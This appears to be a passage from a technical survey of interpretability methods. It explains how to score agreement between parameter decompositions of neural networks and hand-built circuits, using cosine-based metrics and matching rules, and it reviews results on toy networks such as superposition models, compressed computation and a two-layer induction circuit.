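A learned piece that matches its reference with a cosine of 0.9 on both the read and write sides therefore scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as a matrix. The same rule gives the 0.5 between the two splits of the identity matrix, whose axes differ by 45 degrees on both sides (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). Vector and matrix scores for the same pair can differ a lot, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

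Flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the piece $uv^\top$ unchanged, so two runs can find the same piece with opposite signs on both vectors. The matrix cosine is then 1, but the cosine between the read vectors is −1. Anyone who compares one side at a time should ignore the sign or fix it by a convention.

### Averaging over many parts

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) extends the cosine to whole sets. For each reference direction $r_i$, it takes the closest learned direction $\ell_c$ and averages the results:

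$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_c\ \cos(r_i,\ell_c).$$

Bushnaq and colleagues use cosine similarity for toy networks in which each column $w_j$ of a weight matrix is the known direction for one input feature. They compare $w_j$ with column $j$ of every learned piece. In piece $c$, that column is $u_c$ multiplied by the number $v_{c,j}$. A score of 1 means that every reference column has a learned column pointing in exactly the same direction.

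The cosine ignores size, so a learned column with a hundredth of the right length still scores 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also report a mean length ratio,

$$\text{ML2R}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\|u_{c(j)}\,v_{c(j),j}\|}{\|w_j\|},$$

where $c(j)$ is the best match for column $j$. The older attribution-based method had a ratio of about 0.9 in two toy networks, so its parts were about 10% too short, an error that no cosine can detect. The ratio is itself an average and can hide errors, since one part at half the right length and another at one and a half times the right length average to 1.

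Used this way, MMCS also leaves out the rest of the piece. Suppose a piece writes along $w_1$ but reads the first two features equally, with $v=(1,1,0,0,0)$. Its first column matches $w_1$ perfectly, but its Frobenius cosine with the correct piece, which reads only the first feature, is 0.71. A perfect MMCS therefore confirms the write directions but doesn't show whether each piece responds to a single feature.

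### When the best match misleads

Suppose a hand-built analysis has one direction, $(1,1)$, and an algorithm learns two, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each learned direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the reference, even though the two sum to it. When $n$ perpendicular parts of equal length sum to the reference, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with it, which is 0.5 for four parts and 0.1 for a hundred. If the algorithm instead learned $(0.5,0.5)$ twice, both copies would have a cosine of 1, and only the length ratio of 0.5 would show the split.

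Adding the parts together before comparing them solves this problem but can produce meaningless matches. Ten thousand learned directions in a 768-dimensional space will almost always span the whole space, so some weighted sum of them matches any reference exactly, even a random one. A group's score is meaningful only if the parts were chosen for a reason other than matching the reference, such as the model using them together, and are added at their learned sizes.

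Several references can also match the same learned part. Suppose two references are 60 degrees apart and a learned direction lies halfway between them. The learned direction has a cosine of 0.87 with each, so the MMCS is 0.87 even though the decomposition has merged two directions into one. One-to-one matching reveals the merger because it gives each reference a different partner, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the total similarity. If the only other learned direction is perpendicular to both references, the average similarity falls to 0.43.

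In practice, the gap between the two rules can be small. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared them on dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both averages followed similar trends as the training settings changed, and the best-match average was only slightly higher. The difference came from features that already had a partner.

The best cosine expected by chance rises with the number of candidates. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, and exceeds 0.1 in absolute value less than 1% of the time. But the best match to a given reference among 10,000 random directions typically has a cosine of 0.14, or nearly 0.15 if sign is ignored. The chance level is much higher in fewer dimensions. If the references and the learned directions all lie in the same 50-dimensional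 subspace, it is about 0.5 for the best of 10,000.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures the MMCS of untrained decompositions as a baseline. It is 0.126 for write vectors, 0.130 for read vectors and 0.012 for whole rank-one pieces. The last value is lower than the product of the first two because the piece whose write vector matches best is seldom the one whose read vector matches best. A score of 0.13 is therefore at chance level for read vectors but about ten times chance level for rank-one pieces.

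### Rules for deciding what counts as a match

To look for feature splitting, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the write vectors of differently sized decompositions and counts every pair with a cosine above 0.5 as a match. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results. Unlike one-to-one matching, this rule can detect splitting because it allows several matches per part, but the threshold limits which splits it can find. If a direction splits into three equal perpendicular parts, its cosine with each is about 0.58, so all three count as matches, but if it splits into four, each cosine is only 0.5 and none counts.

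*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter rule that compares reading and writing separately. It runs one Hungarian matching on the encoder directions, which a sparse autoencoder uses to detect features, and another on the decoder directions, which it uses to rebuild the activations. Two features count as shared only if both matchings pair them and both cosines exceed the threshold. The same rule would suit the read and write vectors of subcomponents, because it rejects a subcomponent that writes in the right direction but responds to the wrong input.

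Fractional matching is a third option. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each learned feature by its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. They then spread the weight of each feature in one dictionary over the features of the other, matching all the weight on both sides. The matching minimizes the sum of weight moved times $2-2s$, where $s$ is the similarity between the two features, and a smoothing term makes the solution unique.

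For example, suppose one dictionary has a single feature and the other splits it into two equally strong features, each active on a different half of the inputs. Both write the same direction as the original, but the similarity between each one's activation pattern and the original's is only 0.71. The plan sends half of the original's weight to each, so the fractions show the split. But the cost is still 0.59 per unit, so the total counts a harmless split as a disagreement. Suvorikova and colleagues derive these fractions for a problem restricted to the features involved. In a full dictionary, all features share the same possible partners, which makes the fractions harder to interpret.

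### Weighting directions by the data

A plain cosine counts every direction equally, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. Data-weighted similarity takes this into account. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the weighted cosine of two read directions is

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma\,b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\,a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\,b}},$$

which equals the correlation between $a\cdot x$ and $b\cdot x$ across the dataset.

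The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so their plain cosine is 0. If the activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the weighted cosine is $(1-0.01)/(1+0.01)=0.98$. The two directions differ only along the axis where the activations barely vary, so they give nearly the same reading on real inputs. With the same variances, the directions $(0.1,1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ have a plain cosine of 0.98 but a weighted cosine of exactly 0.

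Measured agreement can depend on the dataset. Two directions that pick up the same information on general text may differ on sentences about who gave a drink to whom, so a comparison with a hand-built circuit should also use activations from that circuit's prompts.

Whether a difference between two read directions matters depends on the input data, and for write directions it depends on the later layers. Suvorikova and colleagues account for the later layers with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives that shows how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Comparing $Ju$ with $Ju'$ for two write directions $u$ and $u'$ can show that they have the same effect on the output even though they are perpendicular, or different effects even though they are similar.

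### Comparing what whole heads read and write

To compare whole attention heads, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts with the singular value decomposition $W_{OV}=LSR^\top$ of a head's OV matrix. The columns of $R$ are the directions that the head reads, the columns of $L$ are the directions it writes, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their strengths. Two further matrices separate reading from writing:

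$$M^{\text{read}}=W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}=RS^2R^\top,\qquad M^{\text{write}}=W_{OV}W_{OV}^\top=LS^2L^\top .$$

The Frobenius cosine of two heads' read matrices measures how much their read subspaces overlap, giving the most weight to strongly read directions. The same is true of write matrices and write subspaces. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, this cosine is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses principal angles directly to test whether one head writes into the subspace that a later head's queries read.

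Two heads can read from the same subspace and write to the same subspace but map one to the other differently. Suppose one head copies two coordinates unchanged and another swaps them. Their read similarity and write similarity are both 1, but the Frobenius cosine between their OV matrices is 0. The comparison of heads in the four-layer model therefore also includes the OV matrices.

That comparison also weights the directions by data. It subtracts the average activation, finds the principal axes $\bar Z$ of what remains and their singular values $\bar S$, and replaces $W_{OV}$ with $W_{OV}\bar Z\bar S$ before forming the read and write matrices. Restricting the data to tokens on which a chosen key subcomponent is important focuses the comparison on what the heads move when that subcomponent takes part. Because it subtracts the average, the measure ignores anything the heads do with the part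 of the activation that stays constant.

Two unrelated heads do not score 0 on read similarity. The overlap between two read matrices is never negative, so chance contributions add up instead of cancelling. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* estimates the baseline with random matrices $W$ of size $d_{\text{head}}\times d_{\text{model}}$ and $M=W^\top W$. No direction is special for random matrices, so the average of $M/\|M\|_F$ is a multiple of the identity, and the expected similarity is

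$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{model}}}\left(\mathbb E\left[\frac{\operatorname{tr}M}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}M^2}}\right]\right)^2\approx\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}}+d_{\text{head}}+1}.$$

For heads of dimension 128 in a residual stream of dimension 768, this is 128/897, or 0.143. A simulation with 1,000 pairs gave the same value.

The baseline depends on which random matrices are used. An OV matrix is the product of two weight matrices, and multiplying two random matrices spreads out the singular values, which lowers the expected similarity to about 0.125. For the raw OV matrices, the expected Frobenius cosine is 0 because positive and negative entries cancel. Data weighting also changes the baseline, and no formula gives the new value. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* simulates the weighted baseline by multiplying the random matrices by the same $\bar Z\bar S$. The weighting matters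 most when the data vary along few directions. If they vary along only one, any two heads that read that direction have a read similarity of 1.

### Why query and key weights need their product

An attention head's scores depend on $W_Q^\top W_K$. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top}W_K$ leaves this product unchanged, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows the same for queries and keys with bias terms.

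Suppose an attention head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the two-by-two identity. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives matrices whose Frobenius cosine with the originals is 0, but the head computes the same attention scores.

This freedom affects the comparison even when two decompositions are of the same trained network and so share the same $W_Q$, because the score depends on the basis that training happened to produce. Suppose two query subcomponents write $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ inside the head, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first query axis by a factor of ten and shrinking the first key axis by the same factor doesn't change what the head does, but the write directions become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.98.

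In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that angles between queries or between keys are not properties of the function a model computes. For example, KeyDiff saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity, and it can delete different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. They accept that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about those weights, but want evidence that it is stable across training runs before anyone draws a wider conclusion from it. Read directions don't have this problem, because they lie in the residual stream, which a change of basis for the queries and keys doesn't affect.

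Many models, including the four-layer one, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on position. For two tokens a distance $\tau$ apart, the product becomes $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026), the only changes of basis that preserve this product at every distance are rotations and rescalings within each pair of coordinates. Each pair can still be rescaled by a different amount, so cosines inside the head remain arbitrary. A comparison therefore has to use the product at several distances.

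For subcomponents, the product splits into a sum over query-key pairs:

$$W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K=\sum_{c,c'}\bigl(u_c^\top R_\tau u_{c'}\bigr)\,v_c\,v_{c'}^\top ,$$

up to the small remainders. Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads $v_c$ at the receiving token and $v_{c'}$ at the source token, so it can be compared directly with the QK matrix of a whole head. The number in brackets, multiplied by the lengths of the two read vectors, measures how strongly the pair interacts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds a sign taken from typical activations and standardises the result within each head, because each head applies its own softmax.

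Bento points out that even the product can change without affecting attention, since adding the same constant to all of a token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. In a model without RoPE, subtracting the average source-side activation removes part of this constant, because the average adds the same amount to every source token's score. With RoPE, the average's contribution varies with distance and can affect attention, so it has to be kept.

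Cao and colleagues score the link from one weight piece to a later one by taking the first piece's average output on tokens where the second is active and multiplying it by the dot product between what the first writes and what the second reads. They use a separate formula for queries and keys, because both write into the attention head's internal space and neither reads what the other wrote.

### Checks that do not rely on angles

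Mechanistic Validity's guide *B04 — Weight Alignment* describes a test that compares the main directions of heads in a claimed circuit, and warns that aligned directions may never be active together on the relevant inputs. Geometric comparison can show that a decomposition and a circuit analysis agree on a direction or location, but other evidence is needed to show that they agree on a component's role or the effect of removing it.

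One check is whether two parts are active on the same tokens. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version that takes strength into account:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}},$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations of the two features. They prove that this measure and the cosine of the write directions can vary independently. For example, one feature may write "this is French" for news articles and another may write the same direction for poems. Their write cosine is 1 and their activation overlap is 0.

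Parts that are active on most tokens have a high Jaccard overlap even if they do different things. The query and key subcomponents behind the previous-token behaviour in the four-layer model are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so their overlap is at least 0.965, even though one shapes queries and the other shapes keys. By comparison, two parts that are each active on a random half of tokens have an overlap of about 0.33.

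Comparing labels tests agreement on role more directly, but less precisely. Cao and colleagues have a language model compare text examples for a weight piece with those for an activation feature and score the pair 3 for similar meanings, 2 if uncertain and 1 for different meanings. They then subtract the average score of random pairs to correct for a model that scores pairs too high, because broad labels would otherwise match easily. In the four-layer model, two value subcomponents in layer 1 have the automatic labels "fires on punctuation and symbols" and "punctuation, syntax, and formatting tokens". These labels would probably count as a match, even though the decomposition treats the subcomponents as separate parts.

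For the effect of removal, the size of the damage is too crude a measure. Two ablations can raise the model's loss by the same amount while spoiling different predictions. Suvorikova and colleagues instead record how the whole output changes when each feature is removed, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes over the dataset. If the effects are small and $J$ is the same for all inputs, this causal similarity is a product:

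$$s_{\text{causal}}=\rho\cdot\cos(Ju,Ju').$$

If $J$ is the same for every input, causal similarity is the activation overlap multiplied by the cosine between the transformed write directions. For example, an overlap of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.9 give a causal similarity of 0.72. The product can't exceed the activation overlap in magnitude, so two features that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0 even if they write the same direction. In a real network $J$ varies with the input, so the product is only a guide to the directly measured value. Causal similarity is also a cosine, so it doesn't measure the sizes of the two effects, which have to be reported separately.

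Cao and colleagues use ablation to test how selectively pieces of the weights affect an activation feature. They remove the pieces that appear to affect a chosen feature, then divide the change in that feature by the change in all the others. They divide this ratio by the one for the same number of random pieces, so a result above 1 means the chosen pieces were more selective than chance. The features come from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, so the method isn't judged by features it learned itself.

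### What a comparison should report

A reader can't interpret a similarity of 0.6 between a circuit and a decomposition without knowing the matching rule. This includes whether several parts could be matched to the same counterpart, whether signs counted, which data determined the weights, and which matrices or products were compared. Yao and colleagues also ask for the location in the network, since an angle that is meaningful in the residual stream may be arbitrary inside an attention head.

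The baseline should use the same procedure as the real comparison, including the number of candidates, the data weighting and the method for choosing the best match. Random matrices give a weak baseline because even unrelated parts of a trained network may share structure. Mechanistic Validity compares the heads of a claimed circuit with random sets of heads from the same model, which is a harder test to pass.

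The result can change completely depending on whether single subcomponents or groups of them are compared, since each subcomponent has only rank one and the split into subcomponents may be arbitrary. A comparison should therefore give scores for both, along with the rule used to form the groups.

Finally, MMCS depends on which set the matching starts from. Suppose a hand-built circuit has three directions, and the decomposition marks twelve parts as important on the same prompts. Three of these parts each match a different circuit direction perfectly, and the other nine are perpendicular to all three. Matching from the circuit to the decomposition gives 1, but the reverse gives 0.25. The nine extra parts may be steps that the person missed, or they may serve other predictions that the model makes on those prompts. Ablating them and measuring the behaviour that the circuit was built to explain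 can help tell these cases apart.

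## Toy networks whose answer is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a language model, so researchers also test decomposition methods on toy networks whose correct parts they know or can work out. In some tests, they derive the parts from the trained weights. In others, they infer the parts from the task, which is less reliable because the network may have solved the task in an unexpected way.

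### Features in superposition

The most common test case comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It is a network that squeezes its input features through a smaller hidden layer and then rebuilds them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input has only a few active features, with values between 0 and 1. In the smaller version, five features share two dimensions, and the five columns of $W$ often form a regular pentagon. The larger version has 40 features in ten dimensions.

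Braun and colleagues derive one part for each feature $c$, the matrix $Z^{(c)}=w_c e_c^\top$, which keeps column $c$ of $W$ and sets the others to zero. When only feature $c$ is active, output $k$ is $(w_k\cdot w_c)\,x_c+b_k$ before the ReLU. In a pentagon of unit vectors, $w_k\cdot w_c$ is 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for the other two. If the biases are −0.31 or lower, the ReLU removes this interference with the other outputs, and the network gives the same output with $Z^{(c)}$ in place of $W$.

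The five matrices add up to $W$, each has rank one, and a single matrix is enough when only one feature is active. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) optimises for these same properties, so the reference and the method define a part in the same way. Braun and colleagues call the matrices "reasonable candidates" for the network's true mechanisms.

Both APD and its successor, stochastic decomposition (SPD), recover the directions of the columns almost exactly, but APD's parts are too short:

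| Network | MMCS, APD | MMCS, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

The cosines for the smaller network are weaker evidence than they look. Singular value decomposition can split its matrix into at most two pieces, so it cannot find five parts. Yet its MMCS would be about 0.90 if the columns formed a regular pentagon, because every direction in a plane lies within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes. In ten dimensions, with the columns spread evenly, it would be only about 0.6, so a score near 1 is stronger evidence there. SPD also found the right number of parts in the five-feature network. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents, of which five matched the columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

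Braun and colleagues suspect that APD's parts are too short because its penalty on singular values shrinks them, working against the term that rewards reproducing the output. SPD has no such penalty.

APD is also sensitive to its settings. In the five-feature network, it worked only after Braun and colleagues calculated the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blame this on the strong interference between five features in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD finds the known parts only within a narrow range of settings, and that the number of active components, $k$, matters most. SPD needed less tuning on these networks and gave the same result with different random seeds. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the hidden layer, APD failed to find the correct parts, while SPD still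 matched the columns of $W$ with an MMCS of 1.000.

### Circuits that share weights

Chrisman and colleagues also applied local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) to the five-feature network. It found five subnetworks, their term for directions in weight space, which were nearly parallel to the columns of $W$, apart from some reversed signs. Despite this close match, the error in reconstructing the gradients was 19%, which they relate to interference when several features are active together.

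In that network, each entry of $W$ belongs to a single feature. Chrisman and colleagues wanted circuits that share weights, so they trained a network of the same design to compute $x\mapsto Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. The network has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. They expected one subnetwork per input, carrying that input's contribution to all ten outputs. These subnetworks must overlap, because the weights from the hidden units to any one output are used for all ten inputs.

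L3D decomposed this network into ten rank-one subnetworks with a reconstruction loss of 6.4%, and each subnetwork corresponded strongly to one input. To compare the subnetworks with $A$, Chrisman and colleagues found the main input of each one and multiplied the weights along the paths from that input to the outputs. The resulting coefficients correlated with the entries of $A$ ($r^2 = 0.92$). This correlation does not depend on overall scale, which L3D leaves undetermined.

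Some or all of the remaining 8% of the variation may be the network's error rather than L3D's. The network can only approximate $A$, which describes the task, because all information passes through five hidden units. The product of its two weight matrices therefore has rank five at most, while a random ten-by-ten matrix almost certainly has rank ten. Comparing the derived coefficients with that product instead of $A$ would separate the decomposition's errors from the network's.

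Another experiment tested whether L3D could find larger parts. The network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always active or inactive together. Working by hand, Chrisman and colleagues expected six subnetworks of rank five. They gave L3D eight subnetworks of rank three, and it learned one for each group and left two unused. This agreed with the expected grouping. But rank-one subnetworks represented the network nearly as well as rank-five ones, so the reconstruction error gave little evidence about the expected rank.

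The hardest of these toy networks has four hidden layers and squares each of its five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%. The sparsity setting probably contributed, since it let L3D use only half a subnetwork per sample on average. When given three subnetworks, L3D represented only three of the inputs. Chrisman and colleagues also changed the network's weights along each learned direction. This mostly affected the output for the matching input, although large changes began to affect other outputs. The subnetworks therefore matched the expected parts both in which input they handled and in what changing them did to the outputs.

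### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built another toy network to study what they call compressed computation, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. The network has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, few of them active at once. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the target for each output is $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so it seems the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

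A naive solution would give 50 inputs one neuron each and ignore the other 50. The mean squared error for an ignored active input is

$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx=\frac16,$$

so the average over all 100 inputs is $1/12$, or 0.083. The trained network did better than this and used several neurons for each input. Braun and colleagues therefore expected 100 parts, each computing one function with neurons that it shares with other parts.

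APD and SPD both found about one part per input in $W_{\text{in}}$, the matrix that feeds the neurons. To check these parts, both groups of researchers calculated how much each neuron contributes to each function:

$$\text{contribution}_i=(\text{row } i \text{ of } W_{\text{out}})\odot(\text{column } i \text{ of } W_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ include the fixed embedding, so their rows and columns correspond directly to inputs and outputs, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The contributions of SPD's parts closely matched the network's. APD's were similar but too small, partly because a fixed $k$ sometimes forced it to use more components than there were active inputs, spreading one function over several components.

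Braun and colleagues also tested APD's components by ablation. Removing half of them changed the output only slightly if none of those removed belonged to the active inputs, but greatly increased the error if the relevant ones were included. The exceptions were some components that partly carried a second function, and removing them made the output worse when the input for that function was active.

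APD and SPD disagreed about $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that writes the neurons' results back. APD split it into 100 components, roughly one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all in use together, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which was correct. They favoured the single part after seeing SPD's result, because it seemed to reproduce the network's computations more cleanly and to fit a theory of computation in superposition that was still unpublished. The "known" answer for this matrix therefore came partly from the method being tested. SPD also split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 pieces when the importance penalty was too high, but it then reproduced the output badly.

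### What the neurons were computing

The account of the other matrix has a more serious problem, which a critique first circulated in 2025 identified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, point out that the random directions in the residual stream are not exactly perpendicular. When the network reads the inputs back out of the stream, each one arrives with small amounts of the other 99. Writing this as $W_E^\top W_E=I-M$, the network's output is $(I-M)x$ plus whatever the neurons add. To reach the target $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the neurons therefore have to supply

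$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx .$$

The mixing matrix $M$ has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries are typically about 0.03 in size, since they are dot products of random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's entire advantage depends on these small entries. They trained a simpler network directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$ and varied $M$. With $M=0$, this network did not beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. The error fell steadily as the entries of $M$ grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. A random $M$ had a similar effect to the original one.

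Braun and colleagues' reading could still have been right if the mixing had only helped training find a clever solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it without the mixing. The error immediately returned to the naive level.

The weights also reflect the mixing. The neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace associated with the positive eigenvalues of $M$, and the entries of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ are strongly correlated with those of $M$. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reverse-engineer the network, so their conclusion is tentative, as the "probably" in their title indicates. Weights they built by hand from a factorisation of $M$ performed better than the naive solution but worse than the trained network.

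The earlier comparisons could not have revealed this because they measured only the effect of each input on its own output. Adding up the 50 neuron contributions for input $i$ gives entry $(i,i)$ of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, which leaves out the 9,900 off-diagonal entries, the only ones where $M$ is not zero. After the critique, SPD's parts still match the network's weights, but a part that researchers labelled "computes the function for input 42" also helps to correct errors in other outputs. The decomposition and the human description therefore agreed on where the computation happens, but the human description of its function was incomplete. The critique also weakens one argument for treating $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single part, since that argument relied on a theory of computation in superposition.

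Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) confirm the main result in a follow-up study, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and trained the network on squared error. The network learned only half the functions. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Heimersheim also co-wrote the original study and the critique.

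In the follow-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also got the network to share its neurons by replacing squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For example, one error of 1 has the same sum of squares as a hundred errors of 0.1, but its fourth power is 100 times the sum of theirs. With this loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its error was about 28 times lower than the naive solution's.

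Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could explain by hand most of how this network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An input's encoder weights are about 0.34 for neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the others. The decoder approximately inverts the encoder and so recovers which input was active. When they moved the activations of one input onto the codeword neurons of another, the second input's output was always the strongest. A network built from the codewords and three numbers (the two encoder values and a scale for the decoder) has only 1.13 times the trained network's error.

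Some networks with too few neurons spread each computation over as many neurons as possible, rather than using small sets like these. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds this in one-layer ReLU networks trained on the Universal-AND problem, a logical task. A researcher would have had trouble predicting which arrangement a network would use without examining its trained weights.

### An induction circuit in a two-layer transformer

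None of these networks has attention heads. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers and tested it on the induction head, a circuit that researchers had already described by hand. They trained a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, no MLP layers, and a 16-dimensional residual stream.

Each training sequence has 64 tokens, most of them drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128. A special marker token appears once at a random place and again at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first marker. If a sequence contains "marker, 57" and ends with the marker, the correct answer is 57.

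Christensen and Smith expected the usual two steps of an induction circuit. In the first layer, 57 attends to the marker before it and picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second, the final marker uses that information to find 57 and copies it to the output. They argue that the network can solve the task only this way. Its position encoding enters only the queries and keys, so the values contain no position for a head to copy. This rules out an alternative that is possible in principle, in which the final marker attends to the first marker, copies its position and then attends to the next position.

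The decomposition needed one change. In the original SPD, the importance of a subcomponent depends only on the activation at the current position, so two identical tokens can get the same score even if only one of them matters. Christensen and Smith let the importance predictor attend to other positions. They allowed 100 subcomponents per matrix and scored only the final prediction. The table shows the average number of active subcomponents at each position, and how many different ones each matrix used overall:

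| Matrix | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Other tokens | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0.000 | 5.053 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11 |

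All six matrices are active where the expected circuit needs them. In layer 1, the query comes from the token after the marker, and the key and value come from the marker. In layer 2, the query comes from the final marker, and the key and value come from the token to be copied. The alternative strategy would need a first-layer query at the final marker, but the table has none there. The only notable extra activity is in the first-layer key, which is also active on about 18% of other tokens.

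Christensen and Smith also tested the role of the first-layer head in the original network. When they removed position information from the query of the token after the marker, that token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, even though the marker's key kept its position information. The head therefore relies on position to find the previous token, as a previous-token head should.

Only the second-layer value matrix needed more than one subcomponent. It used 11 in total, about five of them for a given token. A rank-one piece passes on a single number, so it would have to place all 128 possible tokens along one line. Christensen and Smith believe the matrix needs a higher rank to keep the tokens clearly apart. A person would describe the same operation as one step, "copy the token". The two descriptions are compatible, but a part-by-part comparison would give a low score, only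 0.30 if the 11 pieces were perpendicular and equally large.

The decomposed network reproduced the output closely, with a divergence of about 0.0001 from the original predictions. Its attention patterns matched the original closely in the second layer, with a divergence of 0.002, but much less closely in the first, where the divergence was 0.385. If the original head put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 0.002 would mean that the decomposed head put 99.8% there, while 0.385 would mean that it put only 68% there.

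Christensen and Smith do not say which positions account for the first-layer difference. The first-layer query is inactive almost everywhere except at the token after the marker, and a head with no active query subcomponent spreads its attention evenly. The difference may therefore come mostly from tokens whose attention has no effect on the answer. In that case, the decomposition would describe only the part of the head that this task needs. If the difference is instead at the token after the marker, the decomposed network carries out the first step of the circuit differently from the original.

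Christensen and Smith measured the close match in output by setting every mask to its causal importance. A decomposition can pass this kind of single, fixed ablation without capturing how the network computes. Their result supports the claim that SPD found the matrices and positions of the expected circuit, but it doesn't establish that the first-layer head attends in the same way after decomposition. A hand-built analysis would usually rely on this attention pattern to describe the head.

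Another limitation is that the expected circuit comes from reasoning about the task, with some support from interventions, and not from a complete analysis of the weights. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. They also edit sports facts in GPT-2 small, but there is no hand-built circuit for those facts to compare with the edited parts.

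### From toy networks to language models

Toy networks are most useful for exposing faults in a method. Researchers could see APD's short parts and its failure on the network with an identity matrix only because they knew what the parts should be, and SPD's developers could then correct the causes. A success is harder to interpret, because the people tuning the method can see when it reaches the right answer. Chrisman and colleagues, for example, gave L3D five subnetworks for the five-feature network and ten for the network with ten inputs, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

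The inputs are also simpler than text. In most of these networks, features occur independently and equally often, so it's clear where one part should end and the next begin. When Chrisman and colleagues made five inputs always occur together, the expected part covered the whole group rather than a single input. Words and topics in real text fall everywhere between these extremes, and the toy results give little guidance on where to draw the boundaries between parts.

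Results also became less reliable in deeper networks. Braun and colleagues spread the 50 neurons of the compressed-computation network over two layers and found that more of APD's components carried two functions. APD worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. SPD could decompose a three-layer version, but Bushnaq and colleagues report that its results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the neuron contributions of the parts SPD found were systematically too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

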